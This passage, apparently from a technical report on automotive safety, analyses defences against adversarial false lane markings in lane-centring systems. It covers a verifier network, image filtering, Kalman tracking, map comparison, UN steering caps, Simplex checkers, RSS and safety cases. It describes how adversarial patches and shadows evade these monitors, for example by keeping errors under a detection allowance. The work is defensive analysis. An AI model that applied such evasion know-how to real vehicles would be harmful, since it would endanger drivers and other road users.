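The 90% is also uncertain, because the attack on both networks was fairly weak. Xu and colleagues couldn't calculate gradients through the straightening step, so they first altered the image until LaneNet detected the false lane, then altered the strip until the verifier accepted it, and copied those changes back into the image. The second stage could undo some of the first. When they repeated both stages up to four times, the verifier missed 4.4% of false lines, compared with 9.8% after a single pass. Repetition shouldn't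 weaken a well-designed attack, since the attacker can keep the best version found so far. An attacker who optimised both goals together would probably do better, which the researchers suggest as future work.

*AD²* points out that attacks designed to evade a detection system may need too much computation to work against a car in real time. This objection is reasonable when the attacker interferes with the camera's signal during the drive, but weaker when the attacker alters the road, because they can do the computation beforehand.

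The verifier checks only the strip's appearance, so a false lane that follows something resembling paint could pass. Xu and colleagues didn't test the verifier on bright strips in a shadow or on single drawn lines, which took the car using LaneATT out of its lane in 90% of simulated scenarios. The verifier also can't detect lines that the detector missed, because it receives only the lines that the detector reports. It would also accept a real line in the wrong role, such as the road's centre line that kept the car in the oncoming lane in the Tesla test at an intersection.

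The verifier also wouldn't protect a network that outputs a path or a curvature directly. openpilot still reports lane lines, but if they no longer determine the steering, checking them doesn't show whether the path is safe. According to *AD²*, many published checks have the same problem because they need intermediate results that end-to-end systems don't provide.

### What a 5% false-alarm rate means on the road

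The 5% applies to one line in one frame. A car needs two lines to define its lane, so at 20 frames a second the verifier would check 40 lines a second and wrongly reject two of them on average, or 7,200 an hour. If the checks were independent, the chance of one second without a false alarm would be 0.95⁴⁰, or about 13%.

Xu and colleagues also measured how many false lines the verifier missed at other thresholds. The last two columns of the table show their results, alongside the same calculation for each false-alarm rate. In both attacks, the attacker targeted the verifier as well as the detector.

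| False-alarm rate per line | False alarms per hour | Seconds with at least one | Missed, whole-image attack | Missed, patch that shrinks with distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 14,400 | 99% | 5% | 1% |
| 5% | 7,200 | 87% | 8% | 2% |
| 2% | 2,880 | 55% | 21% | 6% |
| 1% | 1,440 | 33% | 50% | 10% |

Even at the 1% setting, a car would have a false alarm every two or three seconds, and the verifier would miss half of the false lines from the whole-image attack. Nearly all alarms would be false, because attacks are rare. If a car encountered a one-second attack once in every thousand hours of driving, the verifier at the 5% setting would raise at most 40 correct alarms and 7.2 million false ones over those thousand hours.

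Software could reject a line only after it fails the check in five frames in a row. If false alarms are independent from frame to frame, this would cut false rejections to about one every 23 hours of driving. The quarter-second delay is tolerable. By the earlier formula, a car at 45 mph that steers at its maximum rate for five false frames would deviate by at most about 13 cm, provided that correct lines then return. Waiting for ten frames would allow a deviation of about 1.06 m, which would take the car out of its lane.

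But the independence assumption is unrealistic. At 45 mph the car moves only about a metre between frames, so consecutive images show nearly the same piece of road. If worn paint or a sharp shadow makes the verifier reject a real line in one frame, the verifier will probably reject it again in the next. The average number of false alarms stays the same, but they come in long runs, so a five-frame rule removes far fewer of them. In the extreme case, the verifier would reject each line continuously for three minutes in every hour.

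Missed false lines cluster in the same way. A pattern on the road that passes the check in one frame is likely to pass in the next few, so the check may not catch the false lane a moment later. Engineers would have to test the verifier on continuous drives to measure how long these runs of misses last. Xu and colleagues tested it on separate images, so their figures can't show this.

### Cleaning up the image

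Image clean-up filters every frame before it reaches the lane detector, without first deciding whether the frame is adversarial, to try to destroy the adversarial pattern while leaving the road recognisable. JPEG compression discards fine detail, bit-depth reduction rounds brightness to fewer levels, and a median blur replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbours. The software can also add random noise.

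In the road-patch tests on openpilot 0.7.0, attacks still succeeded 99–100% of the time when filters of this kind were mild enough not to disturb normal driving. Stronger settings stopped more attacks, but the car then began to leave its lane even when there was no attack.

*On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack* reported similar results for newer detectors. The researchers filtered images in which bright strips had produced a false line, then ran the detectors again. Noise and blurring removed almost none of the false lines. Reducing the colour depth to 4 or 5 bits per channel removed about 10% to 18%, depending on the detector. The most extreme JPEG compression removed 39% to 45%, but it visibly degraded the picture and would probably have harmed ordinary lane keeping. At qualities more suitable for driving, compression generally removed less than 25%.

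A useful filter has to preserve lane lines, which are large, high-contrast shapes. It therefore tends to preserve bright strips and bold patches too, since they share these properties.

### Tracking lines over time

A check over time compares the newly detected line with the position that earlier frames predict. The usual tool is a Kalman filter, which updates its estimate in each frame as follows:

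new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

The gain *K* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the filter treats the measurement as reliable. If *K* is fixed at 0.2 and the detected line jumps 1 m to the right and stays there, the estimate moves 20 cm in the first frame, 67 cm within five frames and 89 cm within ten. Smoothing therefore reduces the effect of a single bad frame but only delays an error that persists.

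Software can also discard any measurement that is too far from the prediction. This stops a sudden jump, but a false line that starts on the real one and leaves it gradually may never differ enough from the prediction in any one frame to be discarded. The rule can't be too strict, because real lane lines change abruptly at exits and roadworks, and a tracker that discarded every unexpected measurement would keep following lines that had ended.

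In the shadow study, tracking with a Kalman filter prevented 58.5% to 68.0% of the false lines from being accepted, depending on the detector. This was clearly better than any of the image filters, but about a third or more of the false lines still got through. The figures count accepted lines rather than lane departures. The researchers also chose the patterns to fool the detectors, not the tracker. An attacker who planned for the tracker could look for patterns that change more gradually as the car approaches.

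A related method uses the detector's confidence. *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering* reports that openpilot's confidence in the lane lines dropped sharply as the car approached an altered stretch of road, but stayed fairly steady on normal roads. The researchers stored the results from the last seven frames, or 0.35 s. When confidence fell below a threshold, the software used the stored result with the highest confidence.

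The software also estimated how uncertain each lane point was, partly by running the network 20 times on the same image with random units switched off. The planner gave less weight to the line with the greater total uncertainty.

Together with changes to the controller and the car's speed, this reduced the greatest lateral deviation in simulation from 0.8–1.2 m to 0.1–0.4 m. In a separate test on a recorded highway drive, the reduction was about 67%, partly because of the stored frames. The method is promising because it reduces the effect of a suspect lane without requiring proof that the lane is false.

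This check is vulnerable because its confidence score comes from the network under attack. The road patterns in these tests were designed only to bend the path, but an attacker could also try to keep confidence high. Even without such an attacker, low uncertainty doesn't prove that a result is correct. The mapping network MapTR, for example, was more certain when it wrongly straightened a fork. The stored frames also help only briefly, because once confidence has stayed low for more than 0.35 s, all seven come from the altered stretch.

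### Comparing the lane with other information

The simplest check is to compare the detected lane with the output of another network that processes the same image. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proposes running an object detector alongside a network that outlines each object, and treating disagreement between them as a sign of an attack. The paper doesn't test lane lines, but a car could similarly compare them with a separate network's estimate of the drivable area. This would fail if the altered scene misled both networks the same way, which is a real possibility because patterns computed for one lane detector often worked on others.

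A detailed map is more independent. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving*, worked out such a comparison for the opposite problem. They used lane detection to find out whether false GPS signals had corrupted a driverless car's estimate of its own position. Their method calculates the car's distance from the lane centre twice, once from its position on the map (*D*ₘ) and once from the detected lines (*D*ₗ). It then adds up the disagreement over time:

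*S*ᵢ = max(0, *S*ᵢ₋₁ + |*D*ₘ − *D*ₗ| − *b*)

*S*ᵢ is the running total at frame *i*, and the software subtracts *b*, an allowance for ordinary errors, in every frame. The system raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold. Suppose *b* is 0.2 m and the threshold is 2 m. A steady disagreement of 0.5 m adds 0.3 m a frame and triggers the alarm on the seventh frame, after about a third of a second. A disagreement of 1 m in a single frame adds 0.8 m, which the subtractions in later frames remove. A steady disagreement of 0.15 m never triggers the alarm, so an attacker who knows *b* can hide an error of that size.

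Shen and colleagues tested the method on 562 simulated GPS attacks. It detected all of them before the car touched a lane line, with no false alarms. However, the attacks came from only four recorded drives, with a new attack starting at each successive moment, so many of them overlap. The zero false-alarm rate is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if it came from 562 separate drives.

The comparison needs lane markings, so the system turns off where the map shows none. Shen and colleagues found that this gap hardly mattered for GPS attacks. Only 15 of 1,813 reached their goal on a stretch without markings, because the attacker couldn't predict where the car's position estimate would fail. Someone who alters a road can choose a place without markings, and in the staged tests the Tesla followed the false line across an unmarked intersection.

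A disagreement between the map and the lane detector doesn't show which is wrong. The map may be out of date after roadworks, the car may have misjudged its position on it, or the detector may have reported a false lane. Shen and colleagues therefore give less weight to whichever source has recently placed the car further from the lane centre. If the lane detector's deviations add up to four times those from the map, this part of the calculation gives the map four times the weight. In their tests, the car also stopped safely when the attack targeted the lane detector instead of GPS. They did not consider attacks on both at once, which they regarded as too difficult at the time.

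Such a check requires knowing the car's position to within centimetres. Driverless cars have the maps and sensors for this, but Shen and colleagues note that simpler lane-centring systems generally lack the maps.

At intersections, which may have no lane paint, the car could check a detected lane against the paths of other cars. *Anytime Lane-Level Intersection Estimation Based on Trajectories of Other Traffic Participants* (2019) estimated lane borders from the movement of traffic within about 0.14 s, with an average error of 14 cm in simulation and 23 cm at real intersections. A follow-up, *Fast Lane-Level Intersection Estimation using Markov Chain Monte Carlo Sampling* (2020), reports an average error of a few centimetres for the course of each lane and suggests using the method to verify maps.

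With an error of 23 cm, the method is accurate enough to detect a false line that leads into the oncoming lane, but not to protect a car on a narrow local road, where the whole margin is 28.5 cm. It also doesn't work without traffic, and it might fail if cars with the same lane-centring software all follow the same false line. Neither study tested the method against an attack.

Lidar can detect some lane markings because paint and asphalt reflect laser light differently, and an altered camera image wouldn't normally affect it. In the earlier tests on online maps, dazzling the cameras led to more unsafe paths, and adding lidar roughly halved that increase.

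Researchers often recommend combining sensors as a defence, but they have rarely tested whether it stops the attacks they study. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception. Sixteen proposed combining sensors, often without evidence that it would work against the attack they described. Only seven studied attacks on systems that combine sensors, and three of those disturbed just one sensor. The three lane-detection attacks in the review all targeted cameras.

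The review also includes a simulated attack on two sensors at once. The researchers inserted a false pedestrian at the same place in the camera image and the lidar data, and the perception system accepted it with a confidence of 0.74. Because they inserted the data directly, the test doesn't show that anyone could produce it on a road. They used a network called PointPillars, which they describe elsewhere in the review as a lidar detector, so it is unclear how much the false image contributed. The result is a reasonable warning against treating agreement between sensors as proof, but it is weak evidence about false lanes.

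### After the car rejects a lane

Xu and colleagues designed their verifier to flag false lanes, not to recover the real ones, and they do not specify what the car should do next. If the verifier rejects one line, the software can estimate the lane from the other, as it does when paint has worn away. If the verifier rejects both, the car has no path to follow, and the driver may need more than a second to take over. Drivers would also soon stop taking the alarms seriously if there were thousands of false alarms an hour.

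Shen and colleagues' driverless car stops in its lane, because there is nobody to take over. At the deceleration they chose, 4 m/s², a car travelling at 60 mph needs about 90 m to stop, and it still needs something to steer by while it brakes. Stopping whenever the verifier rejects a line would also be a poor response, because at a 5% false-alarm rate the car would usually start braking within the first second of lane centring. The car's response to a rejected lane therefore has to be safe even when the lane is real.

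## Limiting what the steering is allowed to do

Some safeguards cap how hard or how quickly the software may steer, whatever lines the lane detector reports. The caps limit the harm from a false lane without requiring the system to judge whether the lane is real, so worn paint can't set off a false alarm. They also stay in place when an attacker misleads the detector. However, they restrict correct steering as much as mistaken steering.

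### The caps in UN rules and in openpilot

A cap on steering torque lets the driver overpower the software. Under UN Regulation 79, the international rule on steering equipment, a driver must be able to override lane centring with no more than 50 newtons of force, roughly the weight of 5 kg (2018 version in Australia's Federal Register of Legislation). At the rim of a steering wheel with a radius of 19 cm, that force produces a torque of 9.5 newton-metres. The cap protects only a driver who is already holding the wheel or grabs it in time.

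A cap on steering rate, such as the 25° a second in the old openpilot, limits how fast the wheel turns. A cap on lateral acceleration limits how sharply the car turns at its current speed. In the bicycle model, the earlier example car reaches 3 m/s² with the steering wheel at about 70° when driving at 10 m/s, but at less than 8° when driving at 30 m/s. A fixed limit on the angle would therefore be too loose on a motorway or too tight in town. A cap on lateral jerk, the rate at which lateral acceleration changes, prevents a sudden swerve.

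The 2018 text of Regulation 79 caps lateral acceleration at 3 m/s² for cars and light vans and at 2.5 m/s² for buses and heavier lorries. Lateral jerk, averaged over half a second, may not exceed 5 m/s³. Regulation 171 covers Level 2 systems, which the UN calls driver control assistance systems. Its original 2024 text sets the same three limits. It also requires that the driver be able to control the result of anything the system does, allowing for reaction time, and suggests limiting the steering output as one way to achieve this.

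Amendments to Regulation 171 have since widened what these systems may do. A first series took effect on 26 September 2025, according to UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 171 de las Naciones Unidas* (2025). GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R171* (2024) summarises the proposal for that series, which covers manoeuvres that the system starts itself and lets some systems skip the request to put hands on the wheel. A UN committee adopted a second series in June 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Highlights from WP.29 AC.1, AC.2 and AC.3 (June 2026)*. During the drafting, Norway's representative warned that more hands-off driving might bring driver assistance too close to full automation, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADAS task force status report to GRVA*. Hands-off driving also makes the torque cap less effective, because the driver has to reach the wheel before overpowering the steering.

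openpilot has similar limits. comma.ai's *Safety* page sets two main requirements: the driver must be able to retake control at once by braking or pressing a button, and the car must not change course too quickly for the driver to react safely. For the second, the company follows the industry standards ISO 11270 and ISO 15622. It translates their lateral limits into 0.9 s of maximum steering to move the car 1 m sideways.

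At that rate, the car would move 0.735 m and reach the edge of a highway lane in about 0.8 s. The drivers in the Level 2 simulator study needed at least 1.18 s to steer after their car began to cross the line. A driver who notices the first movement may steer sooner, but the limit doesn't give every attentive driver enough time to keep the car in its lane.

### How much time a cap buys

A car that starts out driving straight and has a constant lateral acceleration *a* moves *y* = ½*at*² sideways in *t* seconds. The tightest bend it can follow at speed *v* has a radius of *v*²/*a*. The table shows the results of both formulas for a level road.

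| Cap on lateral acceleration | Time to drift 0.735 m | Tightest bend at 20 m/s | Tightest bend at 30 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 0.61 s | 100 m | 225 m |
| 3 m/s² | 0.70 s | 133 m | 300 m |
| 1 m/s² | 1.21 s | 400 m | 900 m |
| 0.5 m/s² | 1.71 s | 800 m | 1.8 km |
| 0.24 m/s² | 2.5 s | 1.7 km | 3.8 km |

Under the UN cap of 3 m/s², a false lane could take a car out of a highway lane in 0.70 s. If the driver needed 2.5 s to respond, the car would have moved 9.4 m sideways by then, more than two and a half lanes. Keeping the car in its lane for 2.5 s would require a cap of about 0.24 m/s², but with that cap, a car travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) couldn't follow any bend with a radius below about 3.8 km.

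Even this cap is slightly too high, because the car is still moving sideways when the driver starts to steer. If the driver steers back at 3 m/s², the cap has to be about 0.22 m/s² to keep the car within the line.

The jerk limit adds a little time. If lateral acceleration rises steadily at 5 m/s³, it takes 0.6 s to reach 3 m/s², and the car crosses the highway threshold after 0.98 s instead of 0.70 s. But the UN rule limits the average jerk over half a second, so acceleration could in theory jump immediately to 2.5 m/s² if it then stayed there for half a second. The car would then cross the threshold after 0.76 s. A real steering motor can't produce an instant jump, so the actual time is probably between 0.76 s and 0.98 s.

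A second cap may add little protection to the first. In the earlier example at 45 mph, the car left its lane in 1.0 s with only openpilot's limit on steering rate. Adding a 3 m/s² cap on lateral acceleration delays the departure by only about a hundredth of a second, because the car is already drifting sideways at 1 m/s when the cap takes effect.

### Why carmakers can't simply lower the cap

Regulation 79 also prevents carmakers from choosing a very low cap. The 2018 text lets them set their own maximum lateral acceleration for each speed range, but that maximum must be at least 0.5 m/s² between 60 and 100 km/h, 0.8 m/s² between 100 and 130 km/h, and 0.3 m/s² above 130 km/h. A cap of 0.24 m/s² would be illegal in all three ranges. At the lowest permitted value for 100 to 130 km/h, a false lane could still take the car out of a highway lane in 1.36 s.

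The minimum is justified because a lane-centring system that stops steering in gentle motorway bends would itself put drivers at risk. The same concern has led to calls for a higher maximum. In 2020 AVERE, the European association for electromobility, proposed allowing 4 m/s² at lower speeds, in mild weather without heavy rain. A refined version in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R79* applied this limit up to 60 km/h and lowered it to 3 m/s² by 80 km/h. At 60 km/h, cars could have followed bends with a radius of 69 m instead of 93 m, but a false lane could have pushed them out of a highway lane 0.09 s sooner. The European Commission, Korea and the United Kingdom supported the proposals, but the UN working party remained divided, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

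A cap on lateral acceleration could be much tighter if the car had data on the shape of the road. For example, if a map shows a bend with a radius of 600 m, the car needs 1.5 m/s² to follow it at 30 m/s. The software could then allow only 0.24 m/s² above or below that value, so a false lane could cause no more than the slow drift in the last row of the table.

Small map errors would use up this allowance, though. If the bend's true radius were 700 m, the car would need 1.29 m/s², and correcting for the map error would take nearly all of the 0.24 m/s². The car would also have to know exactly where the bend begins and keep some of the allowance for side winds. A tighter cap depends more on correct information about the road, so it is less like a safeguard that works without that information.

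### A simple checker with the power to override

Runtime assurance applies the same idea to more than fixed caps. A complex controller drives most of the time, while a simpler program monitors it and takes over before it can do harm. The best-known version is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s. It has three parts:

- The advanced controller performs well but is too complex to verify fully. In a lane-centring car, this would include the neural network.
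- The safety controller performs less well, but engineers can prove that it keeps the system safe from a known set of starting conditions.
- The decision module checks whether the system is still within that set. If the next command could take it outside, the module switches control to the safety controller.

For a car drifting towards a lane line, the set has a simple form. Let *y* be the car's distance from the lane centre, *u* its sideways speed towards the line, *b* the lateral acceleration available for steering back, and *M* the distance from the centre at which the car touches the line. If the switch takes no time, the safety controller can keep the car in its lane as long as

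*y* + *u*²/(2*b*) ≤ *M*

The second term is the extra distance the car drifts while the safety controller stops its sideways movement. If a false lane accelerates the car sideways at 3 m/s² and the safety controller can steer back equally hard, the module has to switch within 0.50 s on a highway, where *M* is 0.735 m. The car is then 37 cm off-centre. On a local road, where *M* is 0.285 m, the module has to switch within 0.31 s, when the car is 14 cm off-centre. If sensing or steering is delayed, the module has to switch even sooner.

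A computer can evaluate this inequality in microseconds, and engineers can prove the program correct, but the proof assumes that *y* and *u* are correct. If the module gets them from the attacked lane detector, *y* stays close to zero while the car follows the false lane, so the module never switches. The safety controller has the same weakness because it also needs a lane to return to.

Simplex can therefore protect a lane-centring car from controller faults without new sensors, but not from a false lane. To guard against a false lane, the car needs a second source for its position in the lane and a second path to steer by. A network that checks the detected lines, such as the verifier, could prompt a switch to that path but couldn't supply it.

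The checker in openpilot avoids this problem by checking less. According to *Understanding the openpilot Safety Model*, a comma.ai blog post about earlier hardware, a separate device called the panda passes the software's commands to the car and enforces limits on them. Developers can change the neural network without touching the panda's code. The panda's checks depend only on what the software has commanded, what the car is doing and whether the driver has intervened. An altered road cannot directly falsify any of these.

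For the same reason, it can't detect a steering command that is smooth and moderate but completely wrong. This may explain why, in simulations by Chen and colleagues, a copy of the panda's checks made no clear difference to accidents caused by steering errors alone. In the earlier example car, their largest steering error would produce a sideways acceleration of about 2.2 m/s² at 50 mph, which is well within the UN cap but enough to take the car out of a highway lane in about 0.8 s. A check with a limit near 3 m/s² would let the command through. Chen and colleagues give the limits for acceleration and braking but not for steering, and they never tested the check on its own, so this explanation is plausible but unproven.

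A checker also needs enough authority to act. Under the 2024 text of Regulation 171, driver assistance may not suppress emergency braking, but it may suppress emergency steering functions if the rules for those functions permit it. A car's emergency lane-keeping function could therefore correctly detect the edge of the road and still not override lane centring.

### Keeping a safe distance to the side

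Responsibility-sensitive safety (RSS) is a set of rules for judging whether an automated car is keeping a safe distance from others. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye published it in 2017 in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. A runtime checker can use these rules to determine when to intervene.

For two cars side by side, the rules ask how far each could move towards the other before both stop moving sideways. Let car 1 be on the left and car 2 on the right, with sideways speeds *v*₁ and *v*₂ that are positive to the right. The minimum safe gap is

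*d* = *μ* + max{0, ½(*v*₁ + *v*₁′)*ρ* + *v*₁′²/(2*b*) − ½(*v*₂ + *v*₂′)*ρ* + *v*₂′²/(2*b*)}

where *v*₁′ = *v*₁ + *aρ* and *v*₂′ = *v*₂ − *aρ*.

- *ρ* is the response time, during which each car might still accelerate towards the other.
- *a* is the greatest sideways acceleration that the rules assume in that time.
- *b* is the sideways deceleration that each car then applies.
- *μ* is a small margin for the ordinary wobble of a car in its lane.

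If the gap falls below *d* and the cars are also too close lengthwise, the situation is dangerous. Both cars must then stop moving sideways towards each other.

The result depends heavily on *a*. If both cars are going straight, *ρ* is 1 s, *a* is 0.2 m/s² and *b* is 0.8 m/s², the minimum gap is 0.25 m plus *μ*, which is easy to keep. If *a* and *b* are both 3 m/s², in line with the UN cap, the minimum gap is 6 m plus *μ*. Cars centred in neighbouring highway lanes are only about 1.5 m apart, twice the 0.735 m between each car and its lane line, so they could never drive side by side. In practice, the rules work only with the assumption that cars swerve much less hard than the regulations allow. A car that suddenly follows a false lane may break that assumption before the checker can respond.

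RSS also needs correct positions and speeds for both cars. It measures sideways movement relative to the lane, so it needs the correct road direction too. Suppose a false lane points 2° to the right and the car follows it at 20 m/s. The car is then moving towards a neighbouring car on its right at 0.7 m/s. Measured against the false lane, however, its sideways speed is zero, and the neighbouring car, which is driving straight, appears to be moving left at 0.7 m/s.

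The formula gives the same minimum gap either way, about 1.4 m with the gentler values, so the checker still detects the danger in time. But it then requires the car to stop moving sideways, which the checker's measurements show the car has already done. The checker would expect the neighbour to correct its course instead. Measuring the gap perfectly wouldn't solve this, because the error is in the perceived direction of the lane.

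Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) was designed to determine when an automated car causes a collision with another road user. On an empty road there is no other road user to measure a distance to, so RSS does not address a car leaving its lane towards a ditch.

### When the car doubts its lane

When a checker or verifier flags a possible error, the car needs a fallback. Becker and colleagues distinguish fail-safe designs from fail-operational ones, and relate the choice to the level of automation. If something goes wrong, a fail-safe system stops assisting and leaves the task to the driver, while a fail-operational system keeps working, perhaps with reduced performance. Continued operation matters most when no driver is ready to take over. comma.ai's *Safety* page describes openpilot as a "failsafe passive system".

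The older comma.ai post goes further and claims that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option". That describes how Level 2 divides responsibility, but it isn't physically true on a curve. At 20 m/s on a curve with a radius of 400 m, a car whose wheels return to straight ahead leaves a highway lane in about 1.2 s and is 3.1 m off course after 2.5 s. If the doubt was a false alarm, the fallback itself causes the lane departure it was meant to prevent.

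Regulation 171 addresses part of this danger. When the system detects that it has exceeded its limits, it must notify the driver immediately and end its assistance in a controllable way. If a front tyre starts to cross a lane marking unintentionally, the system must avoid a sudden loss of steering support and continue to help as far as possible. This is sensible when the lane is real, but it could also keep the car following a false lane.

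Holding the last trusted path avoids the sudden loss of steering. The car can follow this path without the camera for a short time, using its wheel-speed and rotation sensors. But the path soon goes out of date when the road bends. If a straight road leads into the curve described above, the same 1.2 s limit applies. Small errors in direction also build up, so a car at 30 m/s reaches the lane line in 2.8 s if the stored path points 0.5° away from the road. If the false lane developed gradually, the last path that passed the check may already be partly false.

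Slowing down reduces the energy of a crash but does little at first to limit the drift. Braking at 2 m/s² for 2.5 s takes a car from 30 to 25 m/s and cuts its kinetic energy by 31%, but the car still covers 69 m instead of 75 m. Harder braking does more but endangers the traffic behind. If another car follows 30 m behind at 30 m/s and its driver takes 1.5 s to react, it travels 45 m before it begins to brake. If it then brakes only as hard as the car in front, it can't stop in time.

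An alert has no such side effect, but the driver may take longer to respond than the car takes to leave its lane. Existing warnings for inattentive drivers are much slower. Under the 2018 text of Regulation 79, a car may wait 15 s before showing a hands-off warning and 30 s before sounding one, then steer for up to another 30 s before switching off. At 30 m/s, the car would travel 1.8 km during the whole sequence. Such warnings offer almost no protection against an error that lasts a second.

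Stopping the car is the last resort, and the 2024 text of Regulation 171 requires it when a driver remains unavailable after repeated warnings. On a highway, cars that can change lanes on their own or after the driver confirms must also be able to move to a slower or emergency lane during the stop, where this is possible and safe. A car braking at 4 m/s² from 30 m/s takes 7.5 s to stop and has to steer throughout. If the false lane is still in view, the car may leave the road while braking. It could also mistake a false line for the edge of an emergency lane. Even if it stops successfully in a traffic lane, it becomes a stationary obstacle for the traffic behind.

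A gentler fallback would combine several of these responses. When the detected lane is in doubt, the software could keep the last trusted path as its reference, alert the driver, slow down slightly, and temporarily let the new lane change the lateral acceleration by no more than 0.5 m/s² in either direction. On a straight road, a false lane would then take 1.7 s to steer the car out of a highway lane, compared with 0.70 s under the UN cap. If the new lane was real and the road had begun to curve at a radius of 400 m, a car at 20 m/s would also take 1.7 s to drift out, compared with 1.2 s if the software ignored the new lane completely. In 1.7 s, the quicker drivers in the simulator study could start steering, but not always soon enough to stay inside the line.

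## Safety-case arguments for bounding the harm of perception errors

None of the safeguards described so far stops every false lane, so a carmaker that sells lane centring has to show in a safety case that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts from a claim, such as "lane centring in this car is acceptably safe on divided highways". Engineers divide it into smaller claims until they reach claims they can support directly with evidence, such as test results, calculations or driving records. They then explain why the smaller claims together make the larger one true. They also have to state their assumptions, for example that the driver is watching the road, because the evidence may not support the claim if an assumption is false.

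Many engineers draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has different symbols for claims, evidence, assumptions and the steps that divide a claim into smaller ones. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) follows John Rushby's proposal that every step inside the tree should be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. Uncertain reasoning, such as generalising from test drives to all driving, then happens only at the bottom of the tree, where a critic can find it.

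Informal arguments often fail this test. Suppose a carmaker claims that its car will stay in its lane because a verifier rejects 96% of false lanes. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the evidence covers neither the other 4% nor what the car does after a rejection.

### What the standards cover

ISO 26262 is the car industry's standard for functional safety, or protection against faults in electrical and electronic systems. Engineers identify the hazards that a fault could cause, rate them, set a safety goal for each and show that the design meets it. As ISO (2022) explains in the introduction to a companion standard, ISO 21448, this process assumes that the function is safe as long as it works as intended. However, a lane detector can report a false lane without any electrical or electronic fault.

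ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), meaning the absence of unreasonable risk from a system whose specification or performance is inadequate for the situation. It applies to automation from Level 1 to Level 5. In its terms, a railing's shadow could be a triggering condition that exposes a weakness in the lane detector, and the resulting swerve would be the hazardous behaviour. The swerve causes harm only if there is something to hit and the driver doesn't regain control in time.

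ISO gives an example of a Level 2 car with a camera that monitors the driver. Harm occurs only if one condition makes the car follow a wrong path, another stops the camera from detecting inattention, and the driver is inattentive. These events may be related, so their probabilities can't simply be multiplied. Low sun, for example, might both mislead the lane detector and dazzle the driver-monitoring camera.

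Under the standard, the carmaker decides how much risk is acceptable. ISO mentions deriving a limit from traffic statistics, such as one accident per so many kilometres, or comparing an unwanted lane-keeping intervention with a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to be able to handle. The wind comparison suits a brief nudge better than a false lane, which can keep the car steering the same way until somebody intervenes.

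ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers artificial intelligence in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements on the AI component, suitable training and test data, and an assurance argument, which is in effect a safety case for that component. UL 4600, first published in 2020, requires a safety case for a whole vehicle that drives without human supervision. It lists topics the case must address but sets no maximum crash rate. A Level 2 car is outside its scope, although a carmaker could still use it as a checklist.

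A false lane can fall between these documents. The detector's weakness belongs under ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800, while a failure of the electronics that limit the steering belongs under ISO 26262. Each team could meet its own standard while relying on the same driver to deal with whatever is left. Someone has to check that the separate arguments fit together. (Deliberate attacks are a further gap, because ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats.)

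### The hazards of lane centring

The 2018 assessment by Becker and colleagues for NHTSA follows the first stages of ISO 26262. The researchers listed 24 functions of a generic lane-centring system and considered seven ways each could go wrong, such as being lost, too strong or reversed. They found 153 malfunctions, of which 113 could lead to a hazard. They also used a second method to look for unsafe commands, and found 48, with 1,005 possible causes. They combined the results into five hazards.

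ISO 26262 rates hazards on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) scale, from A to D, where D requires the strictest precautions. The rating depends on how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could cause harm, and how easily the people involved can avoid it.

| Hazard | Level 1, or Level 2 with an engaged driver | Level 2 with a disengaged driver, or Levels 3 to 5 |
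|---|---|---|
| Too little steering, so the car leaves its lane or the road | B | D |
| Too much steering, so the car leaves its lane or the road | D | D |
| Unexpected loss of lane centring | B | D |
| Badly coordinated handover between driver and system | B | D, if a person is able to take over |
| Interference with other vehicle systems | B | D |

A false lane can cause either of the first two hazards. The car steers too much if the detector reports a bend on a straight road, and too little if it reports a real bend as straight. These errors have different ratings when the driver is engaged, although in the earlier examples both took the car out of a highway lane in just over a second.

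The lower rating depends on how easily the driver can control the hazard. For a potentially fatal hazard in a common driving situation, ISO 26262 assigns D if control is difficult or impossible, C if the hazard is normally controllable and B only if control is simple. Becker and colleagues place high-speed driving on a divided highway in the highest classes for severity and exposure. A B rating in that situation implies that an engaged driver can easily correct too little steering, but none of the Level 2 drivers in the later simulator study by Paula and colleagues did so in time to stay in their lane.

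The NHTSA researchers questioned whether drivers would stay engaged, so they rated Level 2 twice. They cite one study in which disengaged drivers began to steer about 0.7 s after a warning, and others suggesting that drivers take around 10 s to return their attention to the road. A carmaker whose safety case uses the ratings that assume an engaged driver therefore needs evidence that its monitoring system keeps drivers engaged.

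Each hazard leads to a safety goal. The two goals that matter most for false lanes are to prevent the car from leaving its lane or the road because of too little steering or too much. Becker and colleagues derived 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones from the five goals. Wrong lane information is covered in the additional group because incorrect perception was outside the main scope. One requirement is to detect perception failures that could make lane centring unsafe, including those caused by "ghost markings", skid marks and debris. The researchers don't specify a detection method or an acceptable miss rate. Another requirement limits lateral acceleration but leaves the value "TBD" (to be determined).

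According to Becker and colleagues, redundancy using components of the same type, such as cameras, generally supports every automation level, while mixing different types needs detailed analysis at Levels 4 and 5. This advice is reasonable for electronic faults, since identical cameras seldom break in the same way at the same time, but it needs care when the problem is a false lane. Three identical cameras with the same detector would probably all mistake the same shadow for a lane line, and a majority vote would accept the error. Different kinds of sensor are harder to compare, but their outputs are more likely to differ when one is wrong.

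### When nothing is broken

The same research group turned to perception errors in a later study for NHTSA. *Safety of the Intended Functionality of Lane-Centering and Lane-Changing Maneuvers* (Becker, Brewer and Yount, 2020) applies a 2019 forerunner of ISO 21448 to a generic Level 3 highway system. At Level 3, the safety case can't rely on the driver to correct an error immediately.

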